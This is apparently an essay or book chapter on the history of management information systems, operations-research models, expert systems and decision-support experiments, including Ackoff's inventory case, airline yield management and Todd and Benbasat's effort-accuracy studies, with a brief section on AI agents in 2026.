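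In the order-quantity example, the company buys a part 200 at a time. When it reorders at 40 units, stock averages 100. If the program reorders at 200 instead, only 40 units sell between order and delivery, so stock ranges from 160 to 360 and averages 260. The company never runs out, so nobody complains, but it pays to hold 160 units that it doesn't need.

Ackoff then asked about parts that workers always used together, such as matching nuts and bolts. The same number of each should have been withdrawn the day before, but for more than half of the pairs the numbers were very different, and nobody could explain why.

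By the end of the day, rough calculations showed that the system was costing almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced, mostly in excess stock. Over a year, that would nearly equal the cost of the equipment. Ackoff recommended redesigning the system as soon as possible and refusing the new equipment for the time being. He thought the division's managers should have asked the same simple questions he had, but they felt incompetent to do so, though they would never have let a manual system get so far out of control.

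This is one consultant's account of an unnamed company, and the cost was a quick estimate. It shows how a large error in an automated system can go unnoticed for a year when the people responsible don't feel able to question it, but it is not evidence that people set stock levels better than a correct formula does.

### Ackoff's remedy

Ackoff wanted companies to start by listing the decisions they should be making, which might differ from the ones they were making. One company decided whether to make or buy a part only when it first stocked the part, and it had left some of these decisions unreviewed for as long as 20 years.

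Ackoff then sorted decisions by how well anyone could model them. If a good model existed and could produce a best or nearly best answer, he wanted the computer to make the decision, at least in part. If a good model existed but gave no best answer, he wanted the computer to help managers search for a good one, for example by simulating the alternatives they proposed. If nobody could build an adequate model, he thought the company should do research, or use judgment if it could not wait or the decision did not justify the expense. He therefore favoured automating structured decisions, and he objected to systems that nobody could evaluate.

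For all of these decisions, he wanted the company to record what the manager expected or the model predicted, and later compare it with what happened. He described a company that already did part of this, with a computer model for each of about 200 marketing areas. Every month the marketing manager and staff entered their tentative plans for each area, saw what results the model predicted, and changed the plans until they were satisfied with the forecast. At the end of the month the computer compared the results with the forecast. If the difference was larger than chance could explain, operations researchers looked for the cause and, if it was permanent, corrected the model.

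Such a record lets people test a manager's judgment and a program in the same way. It also makes a bad result harder to explain away, because the forecast was written down first. Ackoff expected every system to have serious faults, so he wanted designers to plan from the start how people would find and fix them. He believed the marketing system was becoming more precise with use, but gave no figures.

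### Little's decision calculus

John Little, an operations researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started from a different problem. He complained in *Models and Managers* (Little, 1970) that managers "practically never use" management science models. In *Comments on "Models and Managers"* (Little, 2004), he called the earlier article a "protest paper" and listed the obstacles he had seen. Many models left out the things a manager could control. Builders had trouble estimating the models' inputs and often omitted whatever they could not measure. Managers did not understand the results, so they went back to their own very simple reasoning.

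C. Jackson Grayson, a business school dean, made a similar complaint after chairing the federal government's Price Commission for 16 months. *Perspectives on MS Applications* summarises his charge that management scientists left real variables out of messy problems and built elegant models that only their colleagues could understand. Grayson said he had used none of their tools explicitly, and would have done no better with them. *Managers without Management Science?* replied, "How does he know?" Nobody could know without a record of what a model would have advised.

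Little proposed that builders give managers a "decision calculus", a set of numerical procedures for processing data and judgments to help a manager decide. It should be simple, meaning easy to understand, and robust, meaning hard to get absurd answers from. It should be easy to control, so that the manager knew what inputs would produce a given output, and adaptive, so that people could adjust it as they learned more. It should be as complete as possible, including important influences even if people had to estimate their effects by judgment. It should also be easy to communicate with, so that a manager could change the inputs quickly and understand the results.

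His example was an online model for setting advertising budgets, which several product managers were trying out. A manager estimated what the brand's market share would be with no advertising, with as much advertising as could have any effect, with just enough to hold the share steady, and with 50% more than that. The computer then fitted a curve to the answers:

share = min + (max − min) × A^γ / (δ + A^γ)

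Here A is spending as a multiple of the amount that holds the share steady, min and max are the lowest and highest shares, and the computer chooses δ and γ to fit the curve to the manager's estimates. Suppose a brand has a 10% share, and the manager estimates that it would have 6% with no advertising, 11.5% with a 50% increase, and 14% at most. Then δ = 1 and γ ≈ 1.94, and the curve predicts a share of about 12.35% if the company doubles the budget. If a point of share is worth $1 million and each additional 50% of the current budget costs $1 million, the first increase brings in $1.5 million, but the second brings in only about $850,000, which is less than it costs.

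The answer depends heavily on the manager's guess. If the manager had estimated 10.8% instead of 11.5%, the first increase would have lost money too. A manager who knows how the inputs affect the output can also adjust them to justify a budget chosen in advance. Little argued that the alternative to using judgment was often to leave out an important influence altogether, and recalled that being allowed to use it had been liberating for people building practical models. Experiments on whether such models improved decisions gave mixed results.

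### Dearden and the single system

John Dearden attacked the total system in the 1960s and returned to the subject in 1972 with a *Harvard Business Review* article called "MIS Is a Mirage". His objection went beyond the different needs of finance and marketing. According to Haigh, he had also questioned the idea of a systems profession in the 1960s, because he thought nobody could be an expert in information as such.

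Dearden accepted that a central staff could write the programs, but he thought deciding what a system should do was part of management. He called the systems approach "merely an elaborate phrase for good management". In his view, a company with poor financial controls should hire better financial managers, because a computer could only lower administrative costs.

The promoters of MIS replied that strategic information had to come from the same records as payroll and invoicing, so someone had to plan the system as a whole. They also said that accountants reported only on the past, when managers needed to know the present and the likely future. Ackoff was closer to the promoters than to Dearden on the need for an overall plan. He preferred a rough analysis of all of a company's decisions to a detailed analysis of one department's, because separately designed systems are hard to combine later.

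Companies did eventually link their data. *Management Misinformation Systems* (Lyytinen and Grover, 2017) reuses Ackoff's title and reassesses his five assumptions. It reports that managers can now draw on data from the whole enterprise, and that this has caused the overload Ackoff described. Dearden underestimated how much computers could integrate, but he was right that linking data would not settle what each manager needed to know.

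### Would better machines have answered the critics?

Ackoff made the clearest claim about a lasting limit of machines when he wrote that no fully computerised system could be as flexible and adaptive as one that included people. His evidence was the marketing system, in which people set the plans, investigated surprises and corrected the models. This example shows what people had to do in 1967, but gives no reason to think a machine could never do it.

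Ackoff later gave a better reason for caution. *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems* quotes his 1979 description of managers facing "complex systems of changing problems that interact with each other", which he called "messes". A model can be right about its own problem and still give bad advice because of something outside that problem. People have the same difficulty, as the two department store managers did when each solved their own problem and together they nearly ruined the business.

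Much more of the case for support rested on how hard it was to model decisions at the time, and that changed quickly. Little estimated that marketing data and computing power for packaged consumer goods had grown about a thousandfold by the mid-1980s. By 1998 he and his co-authors were arguing that the decisions computers could support today were "prime candidates" for automation tomorrow. Bucklin and colleagues expected the extent of automation to depend on the product and the market:

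| | Stable market | Market with a clear trend | Turbulent market |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing product** | Full | Substantial | Partial |
| **Extension of a product** | Substantial | Partial | Limited |
| **Innovative product** | Partial | Limited | Little |

The paper argued that models would do worst where past data were little help in predicting the future, though it conceded that managers had the same problem. It also claimed that writing advertisements could not be automated, but AI models now write them routinely. Predictions about what machines would never do have held up poorly, as has Simon's prediction of when they would be able to do everything.

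For decisions in between, the best arrangement could change over time. Marshall Fisher, who had built models for delivery routes and retail stock, told Little in 2004 that a model running without human involvement had to be very accurate but could be a black box once people had validated it. He said that for supporting a manager, a simple and transparent model always did better than a complex one, and that most of his failures had come from giving managers complex black boxes. But after using a simple system for a while, some managers grew tired of looking after it and understood better what they wanted, and then the company could sometimes automate the decision.

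Lyytinen and Grover thought cheap data had weakened some of Ackoff's other points. To filter out irrelevant information, somebody must know in advance what will be relevant. The supermarket chain Tesco kept selling an unprofitable bread because it attracted highly profitable customers, and a list of each product's profits would not have revealed that connection. Lyytinen and Grover also argued that sharing data can help departments with conflicting goals, because more companies now measure processes that cut across departments. They thought Ackoff's third point still held, since information alone does not produce good decisions, but they also thought computers could now find better decision rules and give faster feedback.

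They favoured what they called augmentation, in which people frame the problem and act on the answer, while data and models do most of the work in between. They compared this to chess, where they said players with powerful computer tools performed best. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, so the comparison no longer supports their case. Their evidence was mostly examples from the business press and their own fieldwork, which makes the essay more useful as a guide to how the old arguments had changed than as proof that augmentation works.

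### Who answers for the result

The argument from responsibility depends less on technology. Chris Argyris, a Harvard scholar of organisations, pointed out that managers answer fully for results although they only partly control the work. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, added that the managers furthest from the work are held most responsible for it and have to rely on abstract summaries. If a computer makes decisions, managers must answer for those too. This is why Fisher's managers refused recommendations they did not understand, and they would still have taken the blame if a more accurate model had failed.

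A manager can be responsible for a system's decisions without approving each one. In Ackoff's inventory case, a manager who signed each order without understanding the reorder point would have let the same errors through. Someone who checked stock levels every month could have stopped them without seeing any individual order. The argument supports giving managers the knowledge and authority to check a system and change it, whether they make the decisions themselves or supervise the system that makes them.

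Checking results has limits too. Argyris distinguished between correcting errors within a given set of objectives, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room at 68°F, and questioning the objectives themselves. He described a large newspaper whose top managers were locked in competition with one another. They believed that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve the problem. A year after they introduced both, some errors had disappeared, but the new system was hiding the more difficult ones. Ackoff's comparison of forecasts with results has the same weakness. It can reveal a wrong forecast, but a company can meet its forecasts every month while pursuing the wrong target. Lyytinen and Grover cite police forces that judge officers by their number of arrests. The officers may concentrate on making arrests and so look successful in the data, whatever happens to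 crime.

Lyytinen and Grover revised Ackoff's demand that managers understand their systems. They thought most modern systems had become too complex for that. In their view, managers should instead understand the business logic, meaning what is supposed to affect what, and judge the system by its outcomes. The manager of a call centre may not know how a program assigns phone lines to staff, but can compare how well different rules perform.

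This departs from Ackoff less than it appears to. He writes that he found the inventory error by plotting stock levels from old reports, without examining the program's code. He needed to know that an order should follow a low stock level, and that workers use nuts and bolts in equal numbers. The reports were already on file, and the division's managers presumably knew both facts. But they lacked the confidence to question the system, and nobody had made it their job.

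## Which decisions went to machines, and which systems were abandoned?

By the 1990s, computers in large companies routinely decided when to reorder stock, whether to approve a consumer loan and how many cheap seats to sell on a flight. Managers had been much slower to adopt tools meant to help with harder decisions. Companies had also stopped using most of the first commercial expert systems, including many that worked.

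### Stock and credit

*Senior Managers and Computers* (Martin and Winch, 1984) reports that until the early 1970s, computing mainly affected the lower levels of organisations and their more structured tasks. Stock reordering was an obvious place to start because companies already had to record what came in and went out. A program needed only a reorder point and an order quantity to turn those records into purchase orders. In the 1960s, the computer in Ackoff's inventory case was ordering parts by itself.

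Decisions about consumer loans also went to machines. A credit-scoring system gives applicants points for facts such as income or years in the same job, with the most points for the facts that best predicted repayment among earlier borrowers. The lender approves applicants who score above a cut-off. The American company Fair, Isaac was selling scoring systems by the end of the 1950s. Credit cards later brought lenders far more applications than their staff could read.

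Lenders could automate only the clear-cut loan decisions. O'Keefe and Preece (1996), in *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, describe loan approval as a very successful area for knowledge-based systems, their preferred term for expert systems. The program first checks that the application is consistent and that the applicant meets basic credit standards. It rejects the clear failures, may approve the obvious good risks, and passes the rest to a specialist. O'Keefe and Preece thought this was most worthwhile when about 80% or more of the cases were routine and the specialist's time was expensive. For example, if a lender receives 1,000 applications a month and a specialist needs half an hour for each, a program that settles 800 of them cuts the specialists' work from 500 hours to 100.

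### Selling airline seats

An empty airline seat earns nothing once the plane has left, so an airline gains by selling spare seats cheaply. But holidaymakers tend to book early and business travellers late, so an airline that sells too many cheap seats in advance has none left for people who would have paid the full fare. American Airlines faced this problem on a large scale after April 1977, when it introduced its discounted Super Saver fares shortly before the United States deregulated domestic air travel.

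American Airlines had been studying how to manage its reservations since the early 1960s (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, *Yield Management at American Airlines*, 1992). The problem was too large to solve at once, so the company's operations researchers divided it into overbooking, discount allocation and traffic management, then combined the answers.

Airlines overbook, accepting more reservations than there are seats, because some passengers don't turn up. If 10% don't, 110 reservations for a 100-seat plane will bring 99 passengers on average. On some days more than 100 will arrive, and the airline will have to compensate those it turns away. It should stop taking reservations when one more would add as much to expected compensation as to revenue.

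Discount allocation settles how many seats to hold back for late, full-fare passengers. Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC published a simple rule for this in 1972. Write f for the full fare, d for the discount fare and D for the number of full-fare passengers who will eventually want a seat. The airline should hold back an nth seat if

f × P(D ≥ n) > d

The left side is the full fare multiplied by the chance that enough full-fare passengers will come to fill that seat. The right side is what the airline can get for the seat today.

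Suppose the full fare is $400 and the discount fare is $150. Past bookings suggest that between 21 and 40 full-fare passengers will come, with each number equally likely. The chance of at least 33 is 8 in 20, so holding a 33rd seat for them is worth $160 on average, more than the discount fare. The chance of at least 34 is 7 in 20, so holding a 34th is worth only $140. On a 100-seat plane, the airline should therefore hold 33 seats and sell the other 67 at a discount. If all the discount seats sell, it will earn $21,690 on average. A cautious manager who held 40 seats, so as never to turn away a full-fare passenger, would earn $21,200. Holding 33 earns about 2% more, which nobody would notice on one flight but which adds up across an airline.

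Traffic management deals with connecting passengers. Suppose one seat is left on a flight from Dallas to Chicago. One person will pay $200 for it, and another will pay $450 to fly through Chicago to Boston. The airline should normally prefer the second passenger. But if the Boston flight is going to fill up with people paying $300 each, the connecting passenger will displace one of them, which leaves only $150 for the seat to Chicago, less than the $200 the first passenger would pay.

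The computer can repeat these calculations as bookings come in, closing and reopening the cheaper fares. Travellers see the price of a seat change, but people still set the fares. American Airlines' system, the Dynamic Inventory and Maintenance Optimizer (DINAMO), was fully operational in 1988, according to the historian Guillaume Yon in *Marketplace engineers at work*. Other large US airlines introduced similar systems at about the same time.

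American estimated that these methods had earned it an extra $1.4 billion in three years, and expected them to contribute more than $500 million a year from then on. Thomas Cook of American thought an effective system could add 5% to 7% to revenue, according to *American Airlines*, a history by INFORMS, the operations researchers' professional society. These are the airline's own figures, and nobody could observe what it would have earned on the same flights without the system.

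A competitor's account also suggests that the effect was large. MIT OpenCourseWare quotes Donald Burr, head of the low-cost airline People Express, as saying that the company was profitable from its first day until American attacked with its Ultimate Super Saver fares in 1985, and that it was then losing $50 million a month. But Burr had an interest in blaming a rival, and People Express had also been expanding very quickly.

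Part of the airline's gain came at passengers' expense. The Los Angeles Times' *New Corporate Pricing Tool Could Be Costly to Consumers* reported in 1991 that the average full-fare ticket had risen from 13.6 cents a mile in 1978 to 21.3 cents, adjusted for inflation. Those figures exclude discount tickets, which the same systems made safer for airlines to sell.

### Executives and their tools

Once a company had installed one of these systems, orders went out or fares closed in the normal course of business, without anyone having to choose to use it. *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age* (Davenport and Harris, 2005) argues that such systems do not wait for a person to identify a problem or start an analysis. It contrasts them with the decision-support tools that companies had offered managers since the 1970s. Some of those tools could do sophisticated statistics, but they generally needed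 a skilled user. They were also usually separate from the company's other software, so a manager who reached a decision with one program had to carry it out with another. Davenport and Harris judge that the tools never caught on nearly as well as software for handling transactions, and they were not surprised that executives had been reluctant to use them.

Others noticed the same reluctance at the time. *Tools for Building an EIS* (EDP Analyzer, August 1979) described hardware and software for "executive information systems", a new name for systems meant to support managers' decisions, but reported that few of them existed.

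Expert systems did not change this. In 1986 O'Keefe and two co-authors thought them a useful way to build decision support. Ten years later O'Keefe and Preece wrote that the vision of an executive solving problems with such a system had not been realised, and they gave two reasons. First, a good DSS fits the needs of one manager or a small group, while a company recovers the cost of an expert system by spreading the same knowledge among many people. Second, DSS users expect to choose which information to gather and which model to run, while an expert system controls the procedure. When a system imposed its own way of deciding, users often looked for ways around it. Several companies that sold general-purpose advisory software for managers, such as Palladian Software, went out of business.

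Spreadsheets are an exception: managers at every level adopted them from the mid-1980s. A spreadsheet lets its user decide what to calculate, which fits O'Keefe and Preece's explanation. But spreadsheets were also cheap and useful for many other jobs, so their success is weak evidence that managers wanted help with decisions in particular.

### What became of the expert systems

Many of the famous early expert systems never went into regular use. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems – a natural history*, reported that four of six landmark systems got no further than a prototype. XCON was an exception. It worked out the components the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation needed to fill each customer's order. The systems that spread in British companies were much smaller. A typical one had fewer than 100 rules, ran on a personal computer and diagnosed faults in one kind of equipment.

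Surveys in Britain found the same modest uses. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, who surveyed businesses for the government's Alvey research programme, described the projects in operation as relatively simple in form and scope. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* found that businesses used expert systems very little, and often in routine roles. Companies mostly gave the systems the routine parts of specialists' work, although they were meant to capture rare expertise.

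Published reports gave a more flattering picture. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours or even seconds. But companies seldom publish articles about their failures, and a system in use when it was described may have been abandoned two years later. Finding out which systems had lasted required a follow-up study.

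Gill traced what happened to the first wave of commercial systems, which companies had built in the early and mid-1980s. Starting from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, Gill located an important subset of the systems through a telephone survey, gathered detailed information on each, and analysed the results statistically and case by case. Most of the systems had fallen into disuse or been abandoned between 1987 and 1992, but about a third were still thriving.

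Gill found that the other systems were short-lived mainly for managerial reasons. Missed technical or economic targets did not seem to be the cause. In some cases users did not accept the system, or the company could not keep the people who had built it. Some projects ran into trouble when they passed from development to maintenance, and some organisations turned to other priorities.

Gill's sample came from a catalogue of reported successes, so the survival rate for all the expert systems that companies started was probably lower than a third. Managerial causes are also hard to separate from technical ones. If a program's rules are so tangled that only its author can change them, the company has a staffing problem when the author leaves, but one that the program's design helped to cause.

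A case at the cosmetics company Mary Kay closely fits Gill's findings. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder et al., 2002) describes an expert system the company used in designing product packaging. The system brought clear benefits and changed how the packaging group worked, but the group stopped using it and went back to its old process.

Engineers at Nokia left a longer record. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, traced eight systems that they had helped to build from 1986 onwards:

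| System | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MATIAS | Analysing farm-loan applications for a Finnish bank | Went into regular use, but its few thousand rules were hard to maintain |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Configured several hundred deliveries, until that business shrank |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | In regular use until about 1992 |
| CabCon | Designing cables | In mainly experimental use until 1996 |
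| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Automatic design failed, but the graphical interface survived |
| Nokia Planner | Scheduling projects | Became a commercial planning tool that people mostly operated by hand |
| NICAD | Designing industrial plants | Became the product of a separate company |
| DXLib | Finding information in technical manuals | Still in use in 2002 |

These were the research centre's most influential applications, so the table is a poor guide to how often such projects fail, but it does show what users kept. Nokia Planner could automatically schedule a project to finish as early as possible, but people mostly preferred to move the tasks around on the screen themselves. RFT users liked drawing circuits directly, but the part meant to design circuits for them was too inflexible, because an engineer's goals and constraints change during the work. In both cases the developers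 set out to automate a task that was only partly structured, and the support tool they built along the way stayed in use longer than the automation.

CabCon partly goes against Gill's conclusion that technical performance was seldom the problem. Its rules could not produce a wide enough range of cables, and it had no graphical interface, so engineers found its proposals unsatisfactory and awkward to correct. DXCON, by contrast, stayed in use for years even though some operations took half an hour.

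### Developers, rules and priorities

Many companies depended on one person for each system. Nurminen and colleagues summarise a study of 130 expert systems at Du Pont, most of which were very small and built by a single developer. This made them quick to build, but if the developer resigned, the company could be left with nobody who understood the program. Du Pont's hundreds of systems therefore look less secure than they did when Time reported on them in the 1980s.

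Even with its developers in place, a company had to keep a system's rules up to date. At Nokia, building a prototype of RFT from experienced engineers' design rules was relatively easy, but maintaining the rules was not. XCON needed extensive re-engineering as Digital expanded it. Credit and stock systems were easier to update, because a lender could recalculate a scorecard from its own repayment records and a reorder formula had only a few numbers to change. To update an expert system, someone often had to ask the specialists what they now did differently and check that a new rule did not conflict with hundreds of old ones.

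This work grew when a system succeeded. O'Keefe and Preece describe small systems that did well enough for the company to extend them to more products. The systems then needed formal budgets, links to the company's databases and sometimes a complete rewrite. A system that stayed small could keep providing a small benefit, but it was easy to neglect.

Some systems went out of use because the work they did was no longer needed. DXCON was widely used for several years and stopped when fixed telephone exchanges became less important to Nokia. It would be odd to count that as a failure. Any survey that measures only whether a system is still running, as Gill's does, will understate how many were worth building.

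The studies disagree about whether management's support affected success. The Du Pont study found no evidence that managers' backing or the problem's difficulty made a difference, though the problem's importance did. *Contrasting successful and unsuccessful Expert Systems* compared four systems at two technology companies and found that the organisation mattered. The successful systems had adequate resources, a commitment to deployment, and developers who responded quickly to users' requests. Four cases are too few to settle the question, but a one-person program may need less management backing than a system that has to work across a department, which could explain the different findings.

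### When a system shifts power

*Power, politics, and MIS implementation* (1983), by the information-systems researcher M. Lynne Markus, argues that users may resist a system because of how its design interacts with the organisation around it. The same software may be welcome in one department and unwelcome in another because it gives the first power at the expense of the second. Managers often blamed resistance on users' dislike of change or on a badly designed program, but Markus thought both explanations were incomplete.

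In the working paper *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation*, Markus (1980) used interviews, memos and design documents to reconstruct events at two large manufacturers. One was a chemical and energy company with annual sales of more than $3 billion, which Markus calls Golden Triangle. Accountants in its divisions had kept their own records and sent summaries to headquarters, so they could explain anything unusual before others saw it. In January 1975 the company began introducing a financial system that put every transaction into one database. Headquarters accountants controlled the database and could look at any division's figures whenever they liked.

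The headquarters accountants were delighted with the system. One division also kept its old ledgers for two years, doubling the effort, and insisted that the ledgers were right whenever they differed from the system. It stopped only when someone took the ledgers away. An accountant in another division complained that the system was "running people rather than people utilizing the system".

The system had real technical faults. The computer was often down, reports came late, and it could take a week to learn that a transaction had gone to an account the system did not recognise. The divisions suffered most because they did all the data entry. But bad design does not fully explain their resistance, which continued after the company had fixed most of the faults by March 1978. A year later, the divisions had accepted the system for balance sheets and taxes but were still resisting its use for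 calculating the profit on each product, information that top managers would use to judge them.

In the second company, two plants received the same production-control system. The Athens plant made metal castings and sent most of them to the Capital City plant for finishing. Athens had to scrap about 40% of its output and often missed its delivery dates, but its customers had no other supplier, and it did not have to show them how far behind it was. With the new system, they would be able to see the delays. Capital City switched to it almost overnight in 1976. Athens, which had more experience with computers, did nothing until the division manager gave it six months to switch.

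Staff at the Athens plant then entered data into the new system but continued to run the plant with the old one. They updated the new database weekly instead of nightly and left out corrections. Headquarters was making decisions from the reports, and several times traced bad figures to Athens. In 1978 a programmer rerouted the plant's data so that it passed through the new system on its way to the old one. After the change, a systems employee said, people at Athens "hardly know the difference".

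Markus conceded that two cases were "little more than suggestive". Athens also had a reason to resist that was unrelated to power, because its own system already did the job, whereas Capital City had been working by hand. The divisional accountants at Golden Triangle likewise had a product-profit report that had served them for almost ten years. Still, poor design alone does not easily explain why the resistance continued after the technical repairs. The Athens case also shows that resistance can do damage without stopping a system. If headquarters had automated its production plans, the program would have acted on figures that nobody at the plant was maintaining.

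People also judged a system by how it changed their jobs. In *Expert Systems Usage*, Gill (1996) used data on expert systems from the early and mid-1980s to test ideas from research on job design, such as the idea that people are more motivated by tasks that they control and that are less routine. How a system changed its users' tasks was significantly related to whether they were still using it in the long run. People have little reason to keep using a program that makes their jobs duller, even if its faster or more consistent decisions benefit the company.

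### Agents and the old order

AI use is widespread but often infrequent. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Both surveys count someone who asks a chatbot to improve an email, so their figures are upper limits on how many firms and employees have handed work to agents.

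The high figure for computing firms suggests that agents are not simply taking over the most structured work first, as earlier systems did. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Programming has routine parts, but much of it is unstructured in Simon's sense. Like stock reordering, though, it lets people find out soon whether the result works. They can run a program against a set of tests, just as stockroom staff find out within weeks whether a reorder point is too low. The earlier systems could use that kind of feedback only where someone had already written down a procedure for the computer to follow, whereas agents can attempt the work without one.

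Repetitive work has also proved harder to delegate than it looks. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems or never develop them, cites a May 2025 Fortune report on Klarna, a Swedish payments company. Klarna had presented itself as "AI-first" and used AI for much of its customer service, but was hiring people again. Most customer questions are routine, but a minority are unusual or come from someone who is upset. Lenders had handled a similar problem by passing difficult applications to a specialist. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, and the models available in May 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026.

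Nobody can yet repeat Gill's survey for agents, because few have been in use for close to five years. Some of the old causes of disuse may matter less for agents. An agent can work from a company's written policies, so staff may not have to turn each change into hundreds of separate rules. It can also help maintain its own software. Better models help less when a department doesn't want to share its figures. An agent that plans production across two plants would need accurate data from both, and a plant in Athens's position would have the same reasons to withhold it.

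## Did decision aids make decisions better?

Records of use don't show whether decision aids improved decisions, because a company may keep a system that doesn't improve its decisions or drop one that does. Companies' own estimates of their gains, such as American Airlines', don't settle the question either. Experiments can get closer to an answer by giving the same decision to people with and without an aid. Researchers ran many such experiments from the 1970s to the 1990s, mostly on students. Some found that the aid helped, others found no difference, and a few found that it did harm.

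### Business games

Sharda, Barr and McDonnell (1988), in *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, complained that claims for DSS rested largely on anecdotes and case studies. They ran their own test with a management game that students in a business strategy course played in teams of three over eight weeks. Teams in one section of the course had a DSS and teams in the other did not.

The teams with the DSS made significantly more effective decisions. They took longer to decide at first, but this difference disappeared after the third week, so a one-afternoon experiment would have covered only the slower period. They also reported considering more alternatives and feeling more confident, though these differences could have been due to chance. The main weakness is that either every team in a class had the DSS or none did. If the class with the DSS was more able or better taught, that could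 explain its better decisions.

Similar experiments with another game had different results. *The Impact of Decision Support Systems* (1989) found that groups with a DSS did not get significantly better financial results than groups without one, and were no more satisfied or confident. In a follow-up, *The Impact of Decision Support Systems ... Revisited*, groups used only the two parts of the system that dealt with production. They did better on manufacturing costs and on one measure of earnings, but only in the second simulated year. The researchers later learned from the students that two of the groups without the system had built informal aids of their own. Because "unaided" groups in such experiments can make their own aids, the comparison may understate how much an aid helps.

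### Less work, same analysis

DSS researchers had assumed that if a computer let people process more information, they would analyse a problem in more depth and so decide better. Todd and Benbasat (1992), in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, tested whether computer aids did lead to deeper analysis. In two experiments, people chose one item from a list according to their own preferences, some with a computer aid and some without. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers used their comments to measure how much information they considered. People with the aid did not use more information than people without it.

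*An experimental investigation of the relationship between decision makers, decision aids* (1993) used the same method to measure how much of the work the aid did. The aid processed between 25% and 40% of the information, but the total processed did not rise. If an unaided person processes 100 pieces of information, a person and an aid together also process about 100, of which the person handles only 60 to 75. The aid made more difference when there were more alternatives to choose from.

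People with an aid did change their method. In a doctoral thesis, *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids* (University of British Columbia, 1988), Todd gave people lists of five, ten or twenty alternatives. In the experiment with the longer lists, people without the aid mostly checked one alternative at a time against all their minimum standards. Almost everyone with the aid instead took one attribute at a time and struck out every alternative that fell short on it, a method called elimination by aspects. The aid presumably encouraged this method by making it easy to screen the whole list at once.

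### Trading effort against accuracy

Todd and Benbasat explained these results with an idea from psychology, that people choose a way of deciding by weighing how good the answer will be against how much work it takes. Suppose someone is choosing among four apartments, has scored each out of 10 on three attributes, and cares most about rent:

| Apartment | Rent (weight 5) | Commute (weight 3) | Size (weight 2) | Weighted total |
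|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5 | 64 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 9 | 73 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 4 | 61 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 8 | 58 |

The thorough method is to multiply each score by its weight and add up the results, which leads to choosing apartment B. It takes 32 steps: reading 12 scores, then 12 multiplications and 8 additions.

Elimination by aspects starts with rent. If the person rejects any apartment that scores below 6, B is out, although it is excellent in every other way. The same cutoff for commuting removes A and D, leaving C. The person has read only seven scores but ends up with the third-best apartment of the four by weighted total.

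A computer aid that removes every apartment below a chosen score with one command cuts elimination from seven steps to two, while the weighted totals still take 32. This makes the worse method even more attractive, and a person who uses the aid will reach a poor choice faster. A different aid could calculate the totals once the user has typed in three weights. The thorough method would then take four steps, making it almost as easy as elimination and giving the user much less reason to avoid it.

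Todd tested this in a third experiment by changing the aid to give more help with adding up differences between alternatives and less with elimination. People adapted to whichever method the aid made easier, and there was evidence that they would use the more thorough one if it became easy enough. Todd and Benbasat later stated this as a general rule in a 2000 paper, which Taylor quotes in *Perceived Effort Saved's Influence on Perceptions of Effort and Accuracy*. Their rule was that an aid should improve decisions when it makes the more accurate strategy "at least as easy to employ" as a simpler, less accurate one.

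Other researchers thought this made people sound too lazy. In the apartment example, the second aid still leaves the thorough method two steps longer than elimination. Under Todd and Benbasat's rule, nobody can count on people to use the thorough method, but someone who thinks a better apartment is worth two more steps will use it. Chu and Spires (2000) argued that people weigh the quality of each method against its effort, rather than simply taking the easiest one that is good enough. According to Taylor, their model fitted some of Todd and Benbasat's own data better than the original model did. In an earlier experiment, people choosing a site for a restaurant also spent longer when a graph's layout did not suit the task, in order to keep their answers accurate.

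Taylor had a more basic objection to how Todd and Benbasat measured accuracy. They told people to choose an apartment as if for themselves, then judged each choice by how close it came to the apartment with the best weighted total. But a person who cannot afford apartment B is right to reject it, however large it is. Earlier research had also found that people thought checking minimum standards was more likely to find the best option than adding up scores. Some participants who seemed to be avoiding effort may therefore have been trying to choose well. The experiments are better evidence about how hard people worked than about how well they chose.

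### Restricting users and guiding them

If an aid steers people by making some methods easier, its designer can choose where to steer them. Mark Silver, an information-systems researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, distinguished two ways to do this. In *User Prescriptions of Decision Support System Restrictiveness*, Silver (1988) pointed out that a manager who relies on a particular system can use only the procedures it offers, even though people usually thought of a DSS as giving managers more options. Silver called this restrictiveness. An apartment program with no command for striking out apartments would be restrictive in this sense.

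Guidance influences how people choose among options without removing any of them. Silver (1991), in *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support*, argued that a system may guide users deliberately or by accident. Putting one command at the top of a menu probably encourages people to use it, even if the designer didn't intend that. Deliberate guidance can be informative, such as a definition of a term, or suggestive, such as a proposed answer to the question on the screen.

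Whether a designer wants restriction or guidance depends on the purpose of the system. Silver (1990), in *Decision Support Systems*, distinguished designers who want to move people towards a particular way of deciding from those who want to let users find their own. Todd and Benbasat (1999), in *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection*, connected restriction and guidance to their own work by explaining both as ways of changing how much effort each method of deciding takes.

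Parkes (2010), in *Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance*, tested guidance on 122 people with little experience of insolvency. They read about a company in financial trouble and decided whether to close it or let it keep trading. Then they answered a program's questions about the case, received its recommendation and decided again. One version of the program gave no guidance, one added definitions, and one suggested answers to some of the broader questions based on the user's answers to narrower ones. Three insolvency specialists had all said the company should close.

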